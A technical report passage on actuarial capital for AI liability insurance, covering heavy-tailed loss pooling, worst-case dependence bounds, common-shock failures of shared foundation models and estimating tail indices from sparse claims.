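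*Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proves that each step towards more equal shares increases risk, so an equal split across three losses is riskier than an equal split across two. This diversification penalty also applies to a reinsurer that pays only the part of each loss above a fixed amount. If losses follow a Pareto distribution only above some threshold, the penalty holds above that threshold.

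*Universal Value-at-Risk superadditivity* (Chen, Lin and Wang, 2026) extends the result to independent Pareto losses with different tail indices, as long as none is above 1. If the assistant has a tail index of 0.7 and the coding agent one of 0.9, their separate VaRs add up to $2.3 billion, and an insurer covering both needs about 11% more than that. Because the tails differ, there is no single loss to compare the pool with, so *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2026) compares it with one loss drawn at random, where each product's chance of being drawn equals its share of the pool. For a reinsurer, this means comparing paying half of each product's loss with paying the whole loss of one product chosen by coin toss. For the two products here, the coin toss has the lower VaR at every confidence level.

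### Positive dependence

For AI products, the more realistic case is a shared cause that makes both losses larger. Miao, Chen and Li (2026), in *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean*, study losses of the form R × Y, where R is a factor common to all products and Y is specific to each. The state of the law could be such a factor. They prove that if R has a Pareto tail with an index of 1 or less, pooling does not lower VaR at any level, regardless of how the specific parts are distributed or depend on one another. An insurer could then study each product's own failures in great detail and still find no combination that saves capital.

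A strong common factor also keeps the effect of pooling small. In the earlier example, each product has a base cost of $1 million or $2 million, and the state of the law multiplies both. If the legal factor has a tail index of 2, each product alone needs $22.4 million of capital and the two together need $43.6 million, so pooling saves only 2.5%. If the tail index is 0.7, pooling increases the capital needed by less than 1%.

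The Gumbel row in the opening table comes from a formula that works for all three kinds of dependence. For large x,

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) ≈ c(1/x)^alpha,

where c depends on the copula and on alpha. It is 2 for independent losses and 2^alpha for comonotonic ones. For a Gumbel copula at alpha = 2, it is

c = 2 + 2 × Γ(1 − 1/(2θ))² / Γ(1 − 1/θ),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With θ = 1.5, c is 3.37, and the VaR is √(3.37/0.005), or about $26 million. At alpha = 0.7, numerical integration gives a c of 1.79 and a VaR of about $4.4 billion.

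The formula also explains why dependence has opposite effects on capital in the first three rows of the table. Positive dependence raises capital when alpha is above 1, because 2^alpha is then greater than 2, and lowers it when alpha is below 1. Chen and Wang report the same reversal for a family of copulas that includes the Gumbel. In simulations with 100 losses and a tail index of 0.8, Miao and colleagues found a higher VaR under independence than under positive dependence at every level they plotted. With tails this heavy, capital depends mostly on the number of separate chances of an enormous loss, and dependence reduces that number by making large losses occur in the same years.

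An actuary who assumes strong dependence as a precaution may therefore set capital too low. At alpha = 0.7, the required capital is $3.9 billion if the two products' losses are comonotonic, but $5.2 billion if they are independent.

With positive dependence, the penalty can fail at some levels. Miao and colleagues give sufficient conditions for it to hold at every level when losses are Pareto, for several copulas. For the Gumbel copula, the condition is that θ is no more than (3 − alpha)/2, which is 1.15 at alpha = 0.7. The copula in the table has θ = 1.5 and doesn't meet this condition, but it still produces a penalty at the 99.5% level. They also construct a case in which the penalty fails. In 80% of years both losses are in the lower part of their range, in the other 20% both are in the upper part, and within each group of years they are independent. Losses in the first group are bounded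 and so have a finite average, which lets pooling help at some levels. Mohammed shows, however, that the penalty can persist even when a catastrophe hits every line of business.

### Why perfect dependence is not the worst case

Comonotonic losses give the highest possible ES for the total, but other forms of dependence can give a higher VaR. VaR equals the smallest total in the worst 0.5% of years. When losses are comonotonic, that total is the sum of each product's smallest loss in its own worst 0.5% of years, $14.1 million plus $14.1 million at alpha = 2. The products' most extreme losses also fall in the same year, where they don't raise the VaR.

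A more damaging arrangement keeps both products' bad losses in the same 0.5% of years but pairs them in opposite order. The assistant's worst loss coincides with the mildest of the coding agent's bad losses, and the other way round. At alpha = 2, some of the pairs are:

| Chance of exceeding the assistant's loss | Assistant ($ million) | Chance of exceeding the coding agent's loss | Coding agent ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
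|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 44.7 | 0.45% | 14.9 | 59.6 |
| 0.10% | 31.6 | 0.40% | 15.8 | 47.4 |
| 0.25% | 20.0 | 0.25% | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| 0.40% | 15.8 | 0.10% | 31.6 | 47.4 |

The smallest total is now $40 million. No other dependence can give a higher VaR. For the total to exceed $40 million, at least one of the two losses must exceed $20 million. Each does so with probability 0.25%, so the total exceeds $40 million with probability at most 0.5%.

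However two losses with the same distribution depend on each other, the VaR of their sum cannot exceed 2 × VaR_(p/2), where p is the tail probability, here 0.005. The research literature usually writes this bound as 2F⁻¹((1 + p)/2), where F⁻¹ gives the loss at a stated percentile and p is instead the confidence level, here 0.995. The sum's VaR can reach the bound if the density of each loss falls steadily beyond its VaR, as a Pareto density does. Otherwise the bound still holds but may be higher than the VaR can reach. At alpha = 0.7, the bound is 2 × 400^(1/0.7) million dollars, or $10.4 billion.

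### The rearrangement algorithm

With three or more products, simply reversing the order no longer works, because three columns of losses cannot all run in opposite directions to one another. Checking every arrangement is hopeless. Hofert, Memartoluie and colleagues (2015), in *Improved Algorithms for Computing Worst Value-at-Risk*, calculate that ten products with only 20 possible losses each have about 10^165 arrangements. They describe and improve a shortcut called the rearrangement algorithm:

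1. Split the worst 0.5% of each product's outcomes into N equally likely slices. Write the smallest loss in each slice in a column, with one column per product.
2. Shuffle each column at random.
3. Reorder the first column so that its largest loss stands beside the smallest total of the other columns, its second-largest beside the second-smallest, and so on. Do the same for every other column in turn.
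4. Repeat step 3 until the smallest row total stops rising by more than a chosen tolerance. That total approximates the worst VaR from below.
5. Run the procedure again with the largest loss in each slice to approximate the worst VaR from above. The last slice has no largest loss, so use the loss at its midpoint in probability.

The run below uses three products, alpha = 2 and four slices. It starts with sorted rather than shuffled columns so that the first arrangement is comonotonic. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and totals are calculated from unrounded losses.

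| Row | Losses at the start | Total | Losses at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1, 14.1, 14.1 | 42.4 | 28.3, 14.1, 16.3 | 58.8 |
| 2 | 16.3, 16.3, 16.3 | 49.0 | 16.3, 28.3, 14.1 | 58.8 |
| 3 | 20.0, 20.0, 20.0 | 60.0 | 20.0, 20.0, 20.0 | 60.0 |
| 4 | 28.3, 28.3, 28.3 | 84.9 | 14.1, 16.3, 28.3 | 58.8 |

The algorithm evened out the row totals and raised the smallest from $42.4 million to $58.8 million. The run that uses the largest loss in each slice gives $76.3 million. With thousands of slices instead of four, the final figures from the two runs would be much closer together. For losses with identical distributions, Hofert and colleagues also give a method that needs no rearrangement. At alpha = 2 it reduces to 2 × √(n(n − 1)/p), which gives an exact answer of $69.3 million for three products.

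The algorithm can get stuck on an arrangement that is not the worst, and nobody has proved that its two figures always converge. In tests with 20 Pareto losses, they converged as the number of slices grew. With 256 slices and up to 1,024 losses, the gap between them widened as losses were added, especially when more of the tails were heavy. Hofert and colleagues therefore recommend checking this gap. They also recommend setting the tolerance as a percentage, because a fixed tolerance of 0.1 in an earlier study was only 0.000004% of the computed VaR and caused much unnecessary computation.

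### Whether regulators should use the bounds

The case for worst-case bounds is that nobody has the data to choose a copula for AI products. An insurer can calculate a bound from each product's loss distribution alone, so it cannot reduce its capital by choosing a convenient copula.

The bounds are wide, however. At alpha = 2, the VaR for the two products could be anywhere from about $15 million to $40 million. For ten products, the worst case is $268 million, compared with $141 million for comonotonic losses and roughly $63 million for independent ones. For two products, the worst case also requires the assistant's loss to shrink as the coding agent's grows within the worst 0.5% of years. That would be odd, because a fault in a shared model or a ruling that widens liability would normally push both losses up.

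When mean losses are finite, a regulator that wants this much protection can add the products' separate ES figures, which takes no algorithm. The total is at least the VaR of the combined loss under any dependence, because VaR never exceeds ES and the ES of a sum never exceeds the sum of the separate ES figures. For ten products with a tail index of 2, the total is $283 million, only slightly more than the exact worst case. At a tail index of 1 or less, the total is infinite, so the regulator would need the VaR bound or firm policy limits.

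An insurer that also knows the variance of its total loss can narrow the range considerably. *Algorithms for Finding Copulas Minimizing Convex Functions of Sums* (Bernard and McLeish, 2015) discusses VaR bounds for this case. The VaR is at most the mean plus √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations, or 14.1 standard deviations at p = 0.5%, and in the worst case the total takes only two values. For 100 losses with a tail index of 3, adding the ES figures gives $877 million. The variance limit is $272 million if the losses are uncorrelated and $553 million if every pair has a correlation of 0.1. At a tail index of 2 or less, the variance is infinite, so this method does not help.

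Knowledge of the technology might reduce the required capital more. Suppose the insurer could establish that a shared fault has a probability of 0.1% a year, and that in all other years the two products' losses are independent and have their usual distributions. Even if every fault caused enormous losses, the 99.5% VaR for the two products at alpha = 2 would be no more than $24.4 million, compared with $40 million under the worst possible dependence. At a fault probability of 0.4%, the VaR could reach $46.7 million. The insurer could not distinguish 0.1% from 0.4% using claims records for a product that changes every few months, so the evidence would have to come from how the products are built and tested.

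The worst case therefore seems more useful as a figure that insurers report beside their modelled capital than as the requirement itself. If the two differed widely, the supervisor would ask what evidence supports the model's dependence assumptions. Uncertainty about the tail index is a bigger problem than uncertainty about dependence. Lowering alpha from 2 to 1.5 raises capital for two comonotonic products from $28 million to $68 million, well above the $40 million needed under the worst dependence at alpha = 2.

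## One model failure that hits many customers

The chat assistant and the coding agent belong to one developer, but most businesses that need AI liability cover are deployers, and one insurer may cover thousands of them. Their chatbots and agents can do different jobs in different industries yet run on the same foundation model, a general AI model that others build products on. If a fault in that model makes all these deployers liable in the same year, the insurer's claims accumulate, even if each policy is small.

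An insurer can limit its hurricane losses by selling policies in several regions. But AI failures are not confined to one region and can cause losses across industries and countries at once, according to a Gallagher Re study summarized in Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*.

### The common shock

In the simplest model there are two kinds of year. With probability q the shared foundation model fails and every policy suffers a systemic loss. In all other years the losses are independent. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, write the loss on policy i as

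Yᵢ = (1 − Z) × (ordinary loss on policy i) + Z × (systemic loss on policy i),

where Z is 1 in a failure year and 0 otherwise. Every policy has the same Z, which makes it a common shock.

Suppose a policy's loss has mean m₀ and variance σ₀² in an ordinary year, and mean m₁ and variance σ₁² in a failure year. Once the kind of year is known, the policies are independent of one another. The variance of the average loss over N policies then has two parts:

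1. Within each kind of year, the usual pooling works. The variance of the average is σ₀²/N in ordinary years and σ₁²/N in failure years.
2. Between the two kinds of year, the expected average jumps from m₀ to m₁. A quantity that equals m₁ with probability q and m₀ otherwise has variance q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)².
3. The total variance is the average of the first part plus the second: [(1 − q)σ₀² + qσ₁²]/N + q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)².

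As N grows, the first term approaches zero, while the second does not change because it does not contain N. Xu and colleagues state this limit. It requires finite variances, which a policy limit guarantees.

Suppose an insurer has 100,000 customers. In an ordinary year, each has a 1% chance of a $50,000 claim. In a failure year, every customer has a $50,000 claim, so the insurer owes $5 billion. Without failure years, the average loss per customer would have a standard deviation of about $16. A 0.4% annual chance of a failure year raises it to about $3,100. With a million customers, the standard deviation would be about $5 without failure years and still about $3,100 with them. Failure years contribute more variance than ordinary claims do once the insurer has three or more policies.

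The losses of any two customers have a correlation of 0.28, close to the 0.25 that the European standard formula assumes between general liability and property, so none of this would look alarming in a correlation matrix.

### A failure just rarer than one year in 200

The capital for the same 100,000 customers depends abruptly on q:

| Yearly probability of failure | 99.5% VaR | 99.5% ES |
|---|---|---|
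| 0 | $54 million | $55 million |
| 0.2% | $54 million | $2.0 billion |
| 0.4% | $55 million | $4.0 billion |
| 0.6% | $5.0 billion | $5.0 billion |

If the annual chance of the failure is 0.4%, the failure lies beyond the 99.5% level, so VaR reflects only a bad year without it, with about 1,100 claims instead of the expected 1,000. At 0.6%, failure years make up all of the worst 0.5%, and VaR includes the full $5 billion. ES does not jump this way because it averages losses over the worst 0.5% of years. At 0.4%, failure years make up four-fifths of those years, so the failure contributes $4 billion to ES.

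An insurer that held $55 million could pay about one cent of each dollar it owed after a failure. If it held the ES figure instead, it would still be $1 billion short. The Swiss requirement, a 99% ES, would be about $2.0 billion, so the insurer would need 37 times as much capital for the same book in Switzerland as it would in France under a pure 99.5% VaR.

Insurers cannot distinguish such small probabilities using claims records, so they have to rely on judgement. An insurer that judges the failure to be a one-in-250-year event saves almost $5 billion of capital. A supervisor should be suspicious of any common shock whose estimated probability falls slightly below 0.5%.

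A one-in-200 standard also applies to each insurer separately. If insurers' failures were unrelated, about one in 200 would fail in a typical year, and the others could take over its customers. If the insurers' customers all rely on one model, the insurers could instead go 200 years without a failure and then all fail in the same year.

### Two studies of growing portfolios

Busse, Dacorogna and Kratz (2013), in *The impact of systemic risk on the diversification benefits*, used a similar model to see how a shared crisis affects the premium. Each policy is exposed to a loss of 10 units six times a year. The chance of a loss at each exposure is one in six in a normal year and one in two in a crisis. The risk loading is 15% of capital, and capital is the risk measure at the 99% level minus the expected loss, which is 10 units per policy in a normal year. Their results for the loading per policy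 were:

| Yearly probability of a crisis | VaR, 1 policy | VaR, 10,000 policies | ES, 1 policy | ES, 10,000 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.03 | 3.23 | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 3.00 | 0.03 | 3.23 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 4.47 | 2.84 | 4.71 | 2.97 |
| 5% | 4.35 | 2.87 | 4.76 | 2.88 |

Without crises, pooling 10,000 policies removes about 99% of the loading. A crisis once in 1,000 years doesn't change the pool's VaR loading but makes its ES loading almost nine times as large. With a crisis once in 100 years, the pool's loading is nearly as high as that of a single policy without crises.

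VaR also gives an odd result when the crisis probability equals the 1% tail. The loading falls from 4.47 for one policy to 1.41 for 50, then rises to 2.84 for 10,000. VaR here is close to the loss in the mildest crisis. In a small book that loss can be similar to the loss in an ordinary bad year, but as the book grows, every crisis comes to cost about the same. An insurer that tested its capital model on a small pilot book of AI policies could conclude that growth would reduce its capital per policy, when further growth would raise it.

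Losses in the study have a fixed size. Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Index insurance under demand and solvency constraints*, let the size of the systemic loss vary. They study policies that pay by a formula based on measurable facts about an incident, with cyber insurance as their example. To the ordinary claims on n policies they add an accumulation loss A with a generalized Pareto distribution:

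P(A > t) = (1 + γt/(ns))^(−1/γ).

Here γ is one divided by the tail index and must be below 1, and s is a scale per policy. The scale of the whole loss is n × s, so doubling the number of policies doubles the accumulation loss at every probability level. Capital now changes smoothly with the chosen confidence level instead of jumping, but adding policies still doesn't reduce the capital needed per policy.

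The insurer in this model pays claims from premiums alone, and the chance that premiums fall short must not exceed ε. This requires a loading per policy greater than (s/γ)(ε^(−γ) − 1), which does not depend on n. With a tail index of 2 and ε at 0.5%, the minimum is 26 times s, or 13 times the average accumulation loss per policy. A real insurer could hold most of that as capital instead of charging it every year. In the model, a higher loading also drives customers away, and the insurer needs many customers for ordinary claims to average out. Lopez and Nkameni conclude that in some cases the insurer may be unable to attract enough customers.

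### Three providers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of foundation model deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. The computing that these models run on is also concentrated, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google providing about 60% of cloud services. A failure can happen without a fault, as when a provider retires or withdraws a popular model and the risks of many businesses change at the same time.

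Spreading customers across providers raises the VaR but lowers the ES. Suppose the 100,000 customers are split equally among three providers, each with an independent 0.4% chance of failing in a given year. At least one fails in 1.2% of years, at a cost of about $1.7 billion. The 99.5% VaR rises from $55 million to $1.7 billion, while the ES falls from $4.0 billion to $1.7 billion. An insurer that manages by VaR would therefore have a reason to keep all its customers on one model.

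A total failure is less likely than the 80% figure suggests, partly because most application developers keep backups. Trout and colleagues also point out that each provider sells several families of models, such as small fast ones and slower ones that reason at length, and that these fail in different ways.

Fast repair also helps, and the second version of the model by Busse and colleagues gives an idea of how much. In that version, a crisis affects only one of the year's six exposures instead of all of them. With 10,000 policies and a crisis probability of 1% at each exposure, the ES loading is 0.56, compared with 2.97 when a crisis lasts all year. The loading is much lower even though crises occur almost six times as often. But each update to an AI model can also introduce a new fault, as OpenAI's update to GPT-4o did.

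Other companies seem less prepared than specialist developers. heise online's *Companies massively underestimate their AI dependencies* reports that IBM surveyed 1,000 senior executives in early 2026, and 73% described their AI systems as deliberately spread over several vendors. Much of this variety came from old systems and from business units that chose separately, so it does not show that one vendor's model can replace another's. IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk* reports that 71% of the executives say switching their main AI vendor or model would be difficult, and 91% do not fully understand their organisation's dependencies. IBM sells services to companies with these problems, but the 91% figure is probably not exaggerated, because executives have little reason to overstate their own ignorance.

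*Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning from the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that losses can spread even when clients use different providers. This fits the benchmark evidence that rival models often make the same mistakes. If providers' failures are not independent, the $1.7 billion expected shortfall is too low.

To quantify this risk, an insurer has to know which model each customer uses and for what. According to Trout and colleagues, nobody systematically tracks what shares of deployed agents depend on the same providers, cloud services and data sources. If an insurer asked on its application form, it would get unreliable answers from the 91%.

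### What cyber events have cost

Cyber insurers have already experienced failures that hit many customers at once.

| Event | Economic loss | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya malware, 2017 | About $10 billion | More than $3 billion |
| CrowdStrike's faulty update, 2024 | $5.4 billion at large US companies | $0.5–1.1 billion of that |
| Amazon Web Services outage, 2025 | – | $38–581 million |

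The $10 billion for NotPetya was a White House estimate. The insured figure comes from Insurance Business' *The US$50 billion claim keeping insurers awake*, which adds that most of it fell under policies that did not mention cyber events. AI liability losses may likewise fall under policies that do not mention AI. NotPetya destroyed companies' own computers and stopped their sales, so a company could claim without proving that anyone was at fault. After a failure of a shared AI model, by contrast, each injured person would have to show that the product caused the harm, and many would never sue. The $5 billion example assumes that every customer faces a $50,000 claim. If only 2% of customers were sued, each would have to lose $2.5 million for the total to reach $5 billion.

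The CrowdStrike outage is the closest parallel because it was caused by a supplier's mistake, not an attack. The security company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, which insures cloud outages, estimated the losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, and expected insurers to pay 10–20% of those losses. Cyber policies usually cover lost revenue only after a waiting period of several hours, so businesses that recovered quickly could claim little. Liability insurance has no such waiting period. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike over losses it put at about $500 million, and CrowdStrike replied that its contract capped its liability. AI vendors' contracts contain similar caps, which leave more of the loss with deployers and their insurers.

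The range for the Amazon outage comes from CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk. It expected the final figure to be towards the lower end, according to Insurance Post's *CyberCube expects AWS outage to have ‘moderate’ insurance impact*. An outage is obvious and its losses mostly stop when the service returns, but a faulty model keeps answering, so harm can build up for weeks before anyone notices.

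AI services are also interrupted. The companies in the IBM survey reported an average of seven AI-related disruptions each over two years, according to heise online. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a CyberCube report by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was available for three days in June 2026 before the US government forced its withdrawal. Anthropic released it again on 1 July with new safeguards. A withdrawal like this mainly costs deployers their own revenue, though a deployer that could no longer deliver a promised service might owe its customers damages.

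Modelled cyber catastrophes are much larger than the events so far. A 2019 study of 23 scenarios estimated insured losses of $14.6 billion for a one-in-100-year event and more than $16 billion for a one-in-200-year event (Insurance Journal, 2019). The costliest scenario, a long outage at a leading cloud provider, would cost $14.3 billion. The study used a hypothetical portfolio of $2.6 billion (Carrier Management, 2019). If that figure is annual premium, the one-in-200-year loss was more than six times premium, while the European charge for liability catastrophes would be based on a loss equal to premium for most AI policies.

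Business interruption made up 92% of the $14.3 billion insured cost of the long cloud outage. Liability claims can have been only part of the remainder, which is about $1.1 billion. An actuary who used the $14.3 billion in an AI liability model would therefore be relying on a figure that includes hardly any liability.

Cyber losses also have a natural ceiling that AI harm may lack. Tom Johansmeyer, an academic who studies catastrophe insurance, argues that cyber events are reversible because companies can restore their systems and data, which limits the largest possible loss. Restoring a backup does not repair a reputation or an injury, however, and an article in the Actuarial Review suggests that the argument may be weaker for AI. The article cites a legal complaint over false statements that ChatGPT made about a Norwegian man.

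### Scenarios for AI

Warnings about AI accumulation are easier to find than loss figures. The broker Aon warned in 2026 that failures at major technology providers could cause systemic losses (Visavadia, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*, 2026). Swiss Re's *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape* (2026) makes a similar point about reliance on a few cloud and AI companies.

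The most developed set of scenarios is the one by Laux and colleagues. They sort AI events into six families:

- legal exposure from how developers build a model, such as copyright and privacy claims
- wrong or harmful output that a person then acts on
- wrong decisions that the AI system carries out itself
- physical damage and injury
- attacks that use or manipulate AI
- failure or withdrawal of part of the AI supply chain

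They consider the last family among the most systemic because it can affect every user of a model at once. The second and third matter at least as much for liability, since a bad update could cause wrong advice or wrong actions at thousands of deployers. One event could also trigger several types of policy for the same customer, from professional liability to directors' liability, so an insurer that added up its exposure line by line could miss part of it. The report gives no probabilities or loss amounts for any family, so an actuary can use it to choose which events to model but not to set q or the loss size.

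The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at Lloyd's, asked its members to rate the potential loss from several AI scenarios, assuming that policies covered it. Members saw considerable potential for losses in professional services, where customers use language models widely, but rated the overall impact of a product recall as minimal. These ratings are opinions about severity and do not estimate how many customers would claim together.

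Trout and colleagues give dollar amounts for the whole economy. They expect catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars to strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. In their worst case, an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage costs the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years, partly because insurers abruptly withdraw cover. They assume the $100 billion figure and don't estimate its probability or tie it to a particular failure. They are also more cautious about insurers' capacity than Henderson and colleagues, who thought the world's insurers could bear a $200 billion cyber event.

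They call on risk modellers and regulators to produce scenarios that insurers could use to set capital. Each scenario would define the event, describe how it spreads among policyholders, and estimate the one-in-100 or one-in-250-year loss. One in 250 would be a sensible minimum, because a scenario that stopped at one in 200 would leave out the $5 billion failure in the example. A liability scenario would need at least three estimates: how many customers use the failed model, what share of them face claims, and how much each claim costs. Cyber models help somewhat with the first but very little with the other two.

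### Which tests of insurability fail

Insurers have traditional criteria for deciding whether they can cover a risk at all. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, apply six of them to the concentration of customers on a few foundation models:

| Criterion | Their verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Losses occur at random | Met | Customers do not choose when a model fails |
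| Probability and size can be assessed | Partly met | Providers publish incident reports, but few failures exist |
| Losses are independent | Not met | All users of the model are affected together |
| The maximum loss is bounded | Not met | The number of users is large and growing |
| The premium is acceptable to both sides | Not met | Few customers would pay for the correlated maximum |
| Insurance does not encourage loss | Largely met | Customers do not control the provider |

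The paper also compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, relying mainly on public descriptions rather than the policies themselves. It finds no product that covers the accumulation of losses across an insurer's customers. It quotes Kevin Kalinich of Aon, who said in the Financial Times that an insurer may be able to absorb a very large loss at one customer but cannot easily price an AI provider's mistake that spreads to many.

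Two of the verdicts are open to question. The maximum loss is unbounded for society, but an insurer can cap its own loss by setting policy limits. Its maximum is then the limit per customer times the number of customers, which is $5 billion in the example. Customers also have some control over their losses, because they decide how heavily to rely on one model and whether to test a backup. Full cover for a provider's failure would give them less reason to limit that reliance or test a backup.

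The paper seems too favourable in classing false answers, or hallucinations, as meeting all six criteria. It counts them as independent because events at different deployers are often unrelated. That may be true of an occasional wrong answer about a refund. But if an update to a shared model makes one type of false answer more common, hallucinations turn the concentration risk into claims at many deployers at once.

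Whether the premium is acceptable depends partly on the capital rule. Suppose investors want a 10% yearly return on capital, and q is 0.4%. The expected loss is about $700 per customer. If the 99.5% VaR sets the capital, the cost of capital adds $55, and cover of $50,000 costs roughly $750 before expenses. If the ES sets it, the cost of capital adds about $4,000, for a total of $4,700. Many businesses would pay $750 and few would pay $4,700, but an insurer holding only the VaR capital could not pay all its claims in a failure year. Insurers have so far mostly avoided the choice by excluding failures of upstream providers and keeping limits low.

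Leung and colleagues say that a serious failure at an AI provider would count against their argument if it caused widespread losses without much disruption to the insurance market. Cyber insurers easily absorbed the losses from such an event, the CrowdStrike failure, partly because their policies had waiting periods and CrowdStrike corrected the fault within hours. Neither waiting periods nor a quick fix would do much to reduce claims for advice that a model had already given.

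## Estimating the tail from few claims

An insurer can calculate the capital for the chat assistant in one line from its tail index, but it has to estimate that index from past losses. Practitioners most often do this with the Hill estimator, introduced in 1975, which uses only the largest losses.

### The Hill estimator

Under a Pareto distribution, the natural logarithm of a loss divided by the threshold averages 1/alpha. The estimator turns this around:

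1. Take the k largest losses and use the next-largest as the threshold.
2. Divide each of the k losses by the threshold and take the logarithm.
3. Average the logarithms. The estimate of alpha is one divided by that average.

Suppose a developer's five largest losses are $40 million, $8 million, $5 million, $4 million and $3 million, and the sixth is $2 million. The logarithms of the ratios of the top five losses to the sixth average 1.28, and the estimate of alpha is the reciprocal, 0.78. If that index applies to all losses above $1 million, as in the running example, the 99.5% VaR is about $880 million.

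The estimate of alpha has a standard error of roughly alpha/√k, where k is the number of large losses. With 20 large losses and an estimate of 1, the standard error is 0.22, and the 95% interval for alpha runs from about 0.56 to 1.44. The VaR is about $40 million if alpha is 1.44 and $13 billion if it is 0.56. The insurer also can't tell whether the expected loss is finite, because it is finite only if alpha is above 1.

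More data would improve the capital estimate, but slowly. An insurer would need around 225 large losses to estimate the capital to within about a factor of two in either direction. If the largest 5% of claims count as large, that means about 4,500 claims in total.

The estimate also depends on the choice of threshold. Peters and colleagues explain that it is too erratic when k is small and tends to be biased when k is large. Statisticians have proposed more than 100 other estimators. When Peters and colleagues applied six methods to all 289 health care cyber losses in their data, the estimates ranged from 0.13 to 0.46, and two other methods gave no usable answer.

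### Losses that are missing, unsettled or out of date

Peters and colleagues began with a database of 132,126 cyber events, but fewer than 3% had both a loss amount and the company details the study needed. Large losses attract more publicity, so they are more likely to be recorded, which distorts the estimated tail more than random gaps would. If a loss ten times as large is twice as likely to be recorded, the tail index in the data is about 0.3 too low. A true index of 1.3 then looks like 1.0, which raises the assistant's calculated capital from $59 million to $200 million. Confidential settlements have the opposite effect if companies are most eager to hide the largest ones. AI developers face both problems because lawsuits are public but most settlements are confidential.

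Many of the largest claims are also still open. In the five-loss example, suppose the $40 million is a plaintiff's demand and the case later settles for $10 million. The estimate of alpha rises from 0.78 to 1.00, and the capital requirement falls from $880 million to about $200 million. The insurer must also allow for claims from harm that has already happened but that nobody has reported yet.

An insurer's own records also omit the part of a loss above the policy limit, but this is the one defect in them that statistics can largely repair. If the limit is $10 million, the insurer records the $40 million loss as $10 million. Taking that figure at face value gives an alpha of 1.00. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026), which applies actuarial methods to AI subscriptions with usage caps, describes the standard correction of treating such a loss as at least the limit. Here that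 gives an alpha of 0.80, close to the 0.78 from the full loss.

The technology also changes faster than claims accumulate. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, or eightfold over a one-year policy. They expect a customer's risk to change materially before the policy renews. European insurers need five years of claims to replace the standard formula's percentages. At that pace, five years would span 15 doublings, and most of the claims would come from discontinued products.

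### From uninsurable to affordable

Peters and colleagues also examined how this uncertainty affects premiums. They calculated the most that a hypothetical risk-averse company worth $1 billion would pay, in each of five industries, to insure up to 10% of its wealth against cyber losses. They compared estimates that used every large loss with estimates from a trimmed Hill estimator, which leaves out the very largest.

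To make up for the losses it leaves out, the trimmed estimator counts the largest remaining loss once for itself and once more for each loss removed. This keeps the estimate right on average if the losses are Pareto. In the five-loss example, leaving out the $40 million loss and counting the $8 million loss twice gives an alpha of 0.84, close to the original 0.78.

On the cyber data, trimming made far more difference:

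| Industry | Largest fall in premium after trimming |
|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 86% |
| Administrative and support services | 93% |
| Information | 99.3% |
| Professional services | 99.5% |
| Public administration | 99.6% |

The paper describes the range as running from uninsurable to affordable. In finance and administrative services, the tail became much lighter as soon as trimming began, and the estimates eventually stabilized, so a few doubtful entries may have produced the heavy tail. In the other three industries, the estimates kept changing with the amount of trimming.

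Such large changes suggest that the biggest losses do not follow the same power law as the rest. They could be recording errors or genuine disasters. Statistical estimation can't settle which, so someone has to find out what each company paid. For AI, the largest loss in any database would probably be Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which is also among the best documented, so an insurer would have no good reason to trim it.

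### Joint extremes are scarcer still

To estimate tail dependence, an insurer needs periods in which two products both had extreme losses. In 120 quarters, or 30 years, each product has about six quarters in its worst 5%. If the losses are independent, the two products will share 0.3 of those quarters on average. With a Kendall's tau of 1/3, the average is 1.5 under a Gaussian copula, 2.6 under a Gumbel copula and 3.1 under a survival Clayton copula. A record with two shared quarters would fit any of the three, although the probability that both products exceed their 99.5% VaR differs by up to a factor of five between them.

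Peters and colleagues ran into this problem with about 30 years of quarterly cyber losses. They combined copulas for pairs of industries rather than fitting one copula to all five industries. The combinations fitted almost equally well, and random variation in the simulation could change their ranking, so the researchers concluded that they could not select a best one. For every pair, the software chose a survival Joe copula, which makes small losses coincide but not large ones. Quiet quarters early in the record may have led to that choice.

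Dependence affected the price much less than the tail did. The quarterly premium for a portfolio of all five industries varied by 8% across four ways of estimating the correlations. Stronger correlation lowered the premium, and the diversification ratio was above 1 in every case, as the theory for very heavy tails predicts. With worst-case bounds, an insurer would not have to choose a copula but would still need each product's tail index.

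### Credibility and Bayesian methods

Actuaries have long had a method for customers with short records. Credibility theory takes a weighted average of the customer's own experience and the experience of a wider group, and gives the customer's record more weight as it grows. Bayesian statistics does the same for a tail index. If the insurer's prior belief is worth m losses and the customer has had k large losses, then

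estimate of 1/alpha = (m × prior value + k × customer's value)/(m + k).

The developer with five large losses has an alpha of 0.78. Suppose the insurer uses a prior alpha of 1.24, the estimate from the French cybercrime data, and gives it the same weight as 20 losses. The developer's own record then gets a weight of 20%, the combined alpha is 1.11, and the capital is $118 million. If the prior is 0.7 instead, which some other cyber studies support, the combined alpha is 0.71 and the capital is $1.7 billion.

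The method stabilises the estimate, but the choice of comparison group then determines the result. In motor insurance, the comparison group is other drivers. An AI developer has no obvious comparison group, and it would need 20 large losses before its own record carried half the weight in the estimate.

### Capital that allows for estimation error

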